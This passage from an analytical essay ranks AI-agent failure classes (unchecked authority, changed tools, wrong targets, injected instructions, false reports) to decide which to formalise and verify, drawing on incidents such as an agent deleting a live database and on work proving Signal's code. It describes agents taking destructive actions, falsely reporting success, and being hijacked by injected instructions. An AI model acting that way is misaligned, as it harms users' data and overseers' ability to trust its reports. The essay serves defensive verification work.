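This approach is limited by the available records. Kumar and colleagues warn that the counts in their registry "do not determine benchmark priorities", and for the same reasons they can't determine what to prove. The public sources rarely include whether a harm was reversible, how much money it cost or how much authority the agent had, so Kumar and colleagues left these out of their analysis. A team therefore can't use the registry to find the most damaging kinds of failure. A team that ranked failures by the number of records instead would probably neglect thefts, because owners often don't notice them.

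### What a capable attacker could do

Attackers can look for whatever is still unprotected instead of repeating old incidents. In 2015, for example, researchers published two attacks on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The attacks, FREAK and Logjam, tricked servers into using deliberately weak encryption left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Hardly any legitimate user still needed the weak options, so a team that set its priorities by ordinary use would probably have ignored them.

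Proofs are especially valuable against attackers. This is a strong reason to formalise attacks first, even though they account for few of the known accidents and losses.

But a list of everything a capable attacker could do would never be complete, and strict defences such as CaMeL's policies can block a lot of legitimate work. A team that thinks only about attackers may also miss failures that involve no attacker, which are more common. For all five models Wang and colleagues tested, replications without an attacker caused more harm than replications of prompt injection.

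A team doesn't always have to choose between formalising attacks and formalising accidents, since a monitor that works on a hijacked agent also works on a careless one. It therefore makes sense to assume an attacker when writing a property, even if an accident prompted it.

### What people stand to lose

A hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible losses to requirements, can begin before the agent has any users, whereas waiting for an incident means that somebody has to suffer it first. Starting early matters most for harms that nobody can undo, such as publishing a medical record.

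TLS again provides a precedent. Millions of people already depended on earlier versions when researchers found many of the attacks on them. The designers of TLS 1.3, which became a standard in 2018, invited analysis while they were still writing drafts. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found that a planned feature could let an attacker impersonate a client, and reported the flaw to the designers before the standard was final.

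The messaging app Signal moved in the same direction. In 2023 it published PQXDH, a way for two people to agree on a key that should resist future quantum computers. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues modelled the published protocol with two verification tools, found some issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve it (*An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, 2023). A design is much easier to change before release, and for Signal's next protocol, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation, the two teams worked together from the start of the design through to the code (Bhargavan, *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, 2025).

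These precedents are less encouraging for agents than they look. A key exchange has few participants and messages, and cryptographers broadly agree on what it should achieve, whereas a coding agent can run almost any command. The designers of TLS 1.3 also knew about the earlier attacks and removed the weak options behind FREAK and Logjam, so their foresight depended partly on past failures. A team without such a history may list many hazards and have no good way to rank them.

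### Flaws that one mechanism can remove

The last approach starts from the solution. In large C and C++ programs, memory errors such as reading past the end of a list have long caused a large share of serious vulnerabilities. Programmers can fix these errors one at a time, or write new code in a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most of them. Google reported that memory errors made up a much smaller share of Android's vulnerabilities after it moved most new code to memory-safe languages, even though it left most of the old code in place.

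Some agent failures may be just as suitable. If a developer gives the test environment its own credentials, no command run with those credentials can damage live data, so the developer doesn't have to predict the commands. Similarly, if the developer approves each tool by a hash of its description, any later change to the description invalidates the approval.

A team risks formalising whichever failures are easiest to eliminate, such as crashes, which had nothing to do with the deletion of Lemkin's database. Memory safety was a good choice because memory errors could be eliminated and caused a great deal of harm.

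### Seven criteria

Ideally, a team would compare properties by the value of the harm each would prevent. If $N$ runs meet a danger, a share $p$ of them end in harm, the average loss is $L$, and the property prevents a share $e$ of the harms, then its value is

$$V = N\times p\times L\times e - K$$

where $K$ is the cost of the legitimate work it blocks or delays. The four approaches emphasise different parts of this formula. Past harms are evidence that $p$ isn't zero. An attacker can push $p$ close to 1 by choosing the situation. Hazard analysis concentrates on $L$, and removing a whole class of flaw makes $e$ large.

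The public catalogues can't supply $N$ or $p$. An operator with complete logs may be able to estimate them for its own agent, but most teams will have to rely on cruder questions:

- Severity and reversibility: how bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? The answer depends on the deployment, since a deletion is much less serious for a team that has tested its backups.
- Confirmed cause: has a controlled test shown that removing the suspected cause removes the harm? If the cause is wrong, $e$ may be zero.
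- Recurrence: has the failure appeared in several unrelated systems?
- Persistence: will it continue as models improve? Wang and colleagues built their replications so that a vendor can rerun them on each new model, at a cost of $0.54 to $47.
- Observable terms: can a program decide from recorded events whether a violation occurred?
- Enforcement point: does every relevant action pass through one place, such as the database or the tool gateway?
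- Cost to legitimate work: how many useful actions would the rule block, and how many questions would the user have to answer?

The fifth and sixth questions can rule out a property however well it scores on the others. A property is ruled out if no program can recognise a violation or if the agent can bypass the monitor.

### A ranking of five failures

The table rates five kinds of failure from 0 to 2 on each criterion, where 2 always favours formalising the failure early. A 2 for cost therefore means the rule would disturb little legitimate work. The ratings and the resulting order are the author's judgement, and no study has tested them.

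| Criterion | Unchecked authority | Changed tools | Wrong target | Injected instructions | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Confirmed cause | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recurrence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Observable terms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enforcement point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to legitimate work | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
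| Total | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Unchecked authority should be formalised first because developers can set exact limits on credentials, spending and publishing, and a gateway can enforce them. A better model may use its authority more wisely, but improving the model doesn't reduce that authority. The main drawback is that asking people to confirm actions interrupts them.

Changed tools come second mainly because they are easy to detect. Comparing a hash takes almost no time and interrupts the user only when a description changes. There is less evidence of real harm than for wrong targets, so a team that loads no outside tools can skip this one.

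Acting on the wrong target causes at least as much known harm as unchecked authority, but it is harder to check for because the monitor has to determine what a command will delete. Newer models also avoid some of these mistakes, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did with the iCloud files. Formalising authority first will reduce this risk too, because an agent can't delete the wrong database if its credentials don't give it access.

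It is hard to decide what a rule against injected instructions should forbid. Labels record where data came from but not which instruction the model followed, and data can leave by routes that nobody treated as a tool, such as the image in EchoLeak. Current models ignored most of the injections found on GitHub, though attackers will adapt. Defences vary widely in how much they interfere with legitimate work. Data-flow tracking let most tasks finish in Wang and colleagues' tests, while CaMeL's policies blocked nearly half of the banking tasks the system could otherwise complete.

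False reports are common, but the evidence so far consists mostly of counts, with few tests of why agents make them. A developer can still require that an agent report "the file is deleted" only after a check has confirmed it. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it covers only claims for which somebody has written a check.

Changing any single rating by one point can't move a failure between the top three and the bottom two. Changing the weights has a larger effect. In the second row of the next table, severity is counted three times. The third row adds a criterion, counted twice, for how easily an attacker could cause the failure on purpose. Changed tools and injected instructions score 2 on this criterion, unchecked authority and false reports score 1, and wrong targets score 0 because they are mistakes by definition.

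| Weighting | Unchecked authority | Changed tools | Wrong target | Injected instructions | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Severity counts three times | 17 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Attackers matter more | 15 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 10 |

Giving more weight to severity moves wrong targets above changed tools. Giving more weight to attackers moves changed tools to first place and injected instructions above wrong targets. Unchecked authority stays in the top two under every weighting, so it is a sensible first choice for a team that can't agree on the weights. The third row probably suits an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, and one of the other rows suits a coding agent that works only on its owner's files.

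### Properties that come from the design

A team could also derive properties from how the system is meant to work rather than from failures. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, did this for a host agent that splits a user's request into smaller tasks and gives them to other agents and tools. They built two models from the documentation of existing protocols and wrote 30 properties in temporal logic, the notation for "always" and "eventually" that CaMeLoT also uses. Sixteen concern the host agent, and 14 concern the stages that each task goes through.

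One property requires every request to eventually receive a response. Another allows a task to count as completed only if it was previously in progress. Such properties can expose problems that incident catalogues would rarely contain. For example, a user may wait forever if one agent delegates a task to a second and the second delegates it back. This fault is serious but unlikely to be reported in the news.

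Writing the properties down also makes conflicts between them visible. Consider two of the 30, in simplified notation:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\bigl(\mathrm{planned}(t)\Rightarrow\mathbf{AF}\,\mathrm{invoked}(t)\bigr)$$

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\bigl(\mathrm{invoked}(t)\Rightarrow\forall u\in\mathrm{parents}(t):\mathrm{completed}(u)\bigr)$$

The first property requires every planned task to start eventually. The second lets a task start only after all its parents, the tasks it depends on, have completed. The third makes the error state permanent. Suppose an agent has to fetch market data before it invests, and the fetch fails permanently. The second property then prevents the investment from ever starting, but the first requires it to start. All three properties can hold together only if no task that another depends on ever fails permanently, so the first needs an exception for failed dependencies.

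The 30 properties would have done little to prevent the failures in the ranking. None of them refers to the user's approval, the object an action affects or where data came from. Lemkin's agent could have planned a database change, sent it to a trusted tool and reported back without violating any of them.

The property closest to the changed-tool rule lets the host agent call a tool only if the tool has passed validation. It doesn't require revalidation when the tool changes, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation component works correctly. Another property lets the host agent respond only after it has *invoked* every task, so the agent could announce success while a task was still running.

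The properties describe orderly coordination, and a deletion can be orderly, so this isn't a criticism of starting from the design. A team could combine the two sources by writing properties from the design and then checking them against records of known failures. If a failure satisfies every property, then a property is missing. Allegrini and colleagues leave checking their properties against real code to future work, so nobody yet knows how many existing systems satisfy them.

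### What the field-wide agenda puts first

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security matter most. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. Formal verification of security properties came ninth.

This broadly fits a ranking that starts with unchecked authority. The two priorities also support each other, because a solver can't prove anything about a policy until a permission framework provides the boundary. Better incident sharing could add details that the public registry lacks, such as whether a harm was reversible.

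The ranking summarises expert opinion and is not a measurement. Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the result. One co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents and, according to the disclosure statement, could see its market expand because of the recommendations on permissions and formal verification. RAND, the research organisation where several authors work, had independent reviewers examine the paper with this in mind.

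The participants ranked cost-effectiveness separately, and neither permission frameworks nor formal verification made the top six. The judgement about formal verification may soon be out of date because proofs are getting cheaper.

### What happens when proofs become cheap?

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the code behind Signal's encryption. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent helps people write a specification in Lean and a team of other agents looks for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the specification people approved. The proofs concern the machine code that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

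The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the total as "over three million lines", but the size of the trusted part matters much more than the size of the proof. According to a WIRED article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the project took four weeks.

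Tolmach and Klaus note that specifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they benefit if clients believe this, but the evidence they cite is independent. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, models' descriptions of real software scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code.

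Signal supports their argument in a less obvious way. DeepMind's team could take its main goals from cryptographers, who had already defined properties such as forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages). Chaudhuri and colleagues proved forward secrecy, authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange. They also proved that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has broken into it. Agents have no comparable list of properties, and the 30 from Allegrini and colleagues don't yet fill that gap.

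Formalising Signal also required deciding how much of it to cover. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not to all of libsignal. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing.

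Past failures were still useful for testing the specification. According to the WIRED article, DeepMind's system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. But when the team ran it on older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass. This is good evidence that the specification excludes at least some real mistakes. An agent developer could test a specification in the same way by checking that the rebuilt Replit incident violates it and that the matched control doesn't.

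Proofs that take little effort can also help people choose what to specify. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. *PerMIT*, which protects agents' memory, reports that converting its proofs into a form a computer could check revealed errors in its specification. Skill in choosing properties may therefore become less scarce as people learn from many quick attempts, though they will still need to notice when a proof succeeded for the wrong reason.

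Even if proofs took almost no effort to write, a team would still have reason to rank failures instead of formalising everything, because $K$ doesn't fall with the effort of a proof. Every additional rule can block useful work or add another question for the user, and somebody has to review each specification. Sun and colleagues found that their agent structured its proofs differently from the human experts, which did no harm because people had already specified what the code had to do. For Lemkin's database, a model might soon write the proof of the approval rule in minutes, but his team would still have to decide whether an approval given on Monday should allow a deletion on Friday.
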